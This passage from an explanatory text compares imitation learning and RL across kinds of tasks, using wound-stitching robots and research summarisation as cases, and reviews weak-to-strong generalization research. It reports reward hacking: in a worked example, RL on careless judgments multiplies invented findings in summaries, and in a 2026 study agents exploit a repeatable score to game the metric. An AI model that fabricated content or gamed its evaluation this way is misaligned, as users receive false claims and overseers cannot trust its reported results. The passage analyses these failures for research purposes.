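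| Answers | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People do it well, mistakes are easy to undo, and deployment resembles the data | Demonstrations alone | Strong |
| People do it well, but the demonstrations don't show recovery | Live corrections, or demonstrations with small disturbances | Strong in theory, moderate in practice |
| People do it only moderately well but judge it well | Demonstrations, then a learned reward with fresh judgments during training | Moderate, because the reward stage usually added human effort |
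| Nobody can demonstrate it, people judge it easily, and attempts make some progress | Comparisons and RL | Moderate, from a few simulated tasks |
| The system almost never succeeds by trial | Varied demonstrations first, then a reward | Strong for programmed rewards, moderate for learned ones |
| Deployment will put the system in new physical situations, and practice is safe | Practice with a reward, kept near the demonstrations at first | Strong in simulation with programmed rewards, weak for learned ones |
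| Mistakes are permanent, and there is no good simulator | Demonstrations and close supervision, without free practice | Weak |
| A good result can hide bad reasoning, and people can judge the steps | Step judgments | Moderate, almost all from mathematics |
| Early actions can distort later evaluation, and people can judge each action | MONA | Weak |
| Nobody can do the task or judge it | No tested method | None |

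### Stitching a wound and summarizing research

Most considerations favor imitation for a robot that stitches wounds. Surgeons can do the task well and can judge individual stitches. They can remove a loose stitch, but they may not be able to repair a torn vessel. Tissue differs between patients. A robot moving at random will practically never place a good stitch.

Surgeons should therefore begin by giving demonstrations on varied artificial tissue, including some that start from a badly placed needle. They can then correct the robot as it works on the same material. RL could come last, still on artificial tissue, with a surgeon's verdict as the reward and a penalty for departing from the cloned movements. Xu and colleagues used this combination to make a robot faster and more reliable at tasks with screws and cables, though tissue is softer and more variable. Surgeons should judge needle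 angle and thread tension as well as the finished row of stitches, because a wound can look neatly closed even when the thread is too tight.

Research summaries call for a different plan. Specialists write them well but slowly, and a language model can already produce acceptable drafts, so it needs few attempts to find a good one. Practice also carries little risk, because an editor can fix a bad draft before anyone relies on it. Judging the summaries is harder. Anyone can tell whether a summary reads well, but an evaluator has to read the paper to notice an invented finding.

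Suppose that 5 percent of a model's summaries contain an invented finding, and that judges who haven't read the paper prefer those summaries 60 percent of the time because they sound more striking. The fitted reward is then higher for summaries with an invented finding by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of an invented finding by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, which raises the share of such summaries from 5 to 75 percent. A model trained to imitate the original model's summaries would stay near 5 percent. If the judges check the paper and prefer the faithful summary 90 percent of the time, the same reward training makes invented findings almost disappear.

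It makes sense to start with a modest number of summaries written by specialists and spend most of the remaining effort checking each claim against the paper. Quick comparisons can be used to judge only clarity, with accuracy as a separate requirement. If nobody has time to check claims, SFT on careful summaries is safer than RL on careless judgments.

### Tasks that people can neither do nor judge

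A million lines of complicated code may be beyond anyone's ability to write or to review. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by analogy, with a weak model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. They measured the result as

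performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. Perfect imitation of the supervisor would have recovered none of it. GPT-4 probably did better because it already had much of the ability it needed, so the labels only had to indicate the task. It still copied some of the supervisor's errors. An extra loss term that rewarded confidence in its own answers reduced this copying, and with the weakest supervisor it raised the typical recovery from about 25 to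 nearly 80 percent of the gap.

The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is what a learned reward must do. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems that people cannot evaluate.

Later results are mixed. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student trained with the confidence loss did worse than its GPT-2 supervisor on one set of yes-or-no questions, with a recovery of −11 percent. Using the weak labels more selectively raised the recovery to 15 percent. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that training briefly on biased labels does not generally lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data.

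In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting chat preferences and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on checking mathematics and code. But when the team tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

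The agents could also submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they found ways to exploit the score. In the mathematics test, for example, they used the fact that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. The scores came from correct labels that the experimenters had withheld. A task that nobody can judge would have no such labels to guide the agents' search or expose a shortcut.

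Burns and colleagues give two further reasons why their experiments may be easier than the real problem. Models learn a great deal about people in pretraining, so a future system may find it easier to imitate a human supervisor's errors than GPT-4 found it to imitate GPT-2's. People can also do the test tasks, and the strong models had probably read human solutions to similar problems. Abilities beyond any human's would not appear in that text, so a few imperfect labels might not be enough to elicit them.
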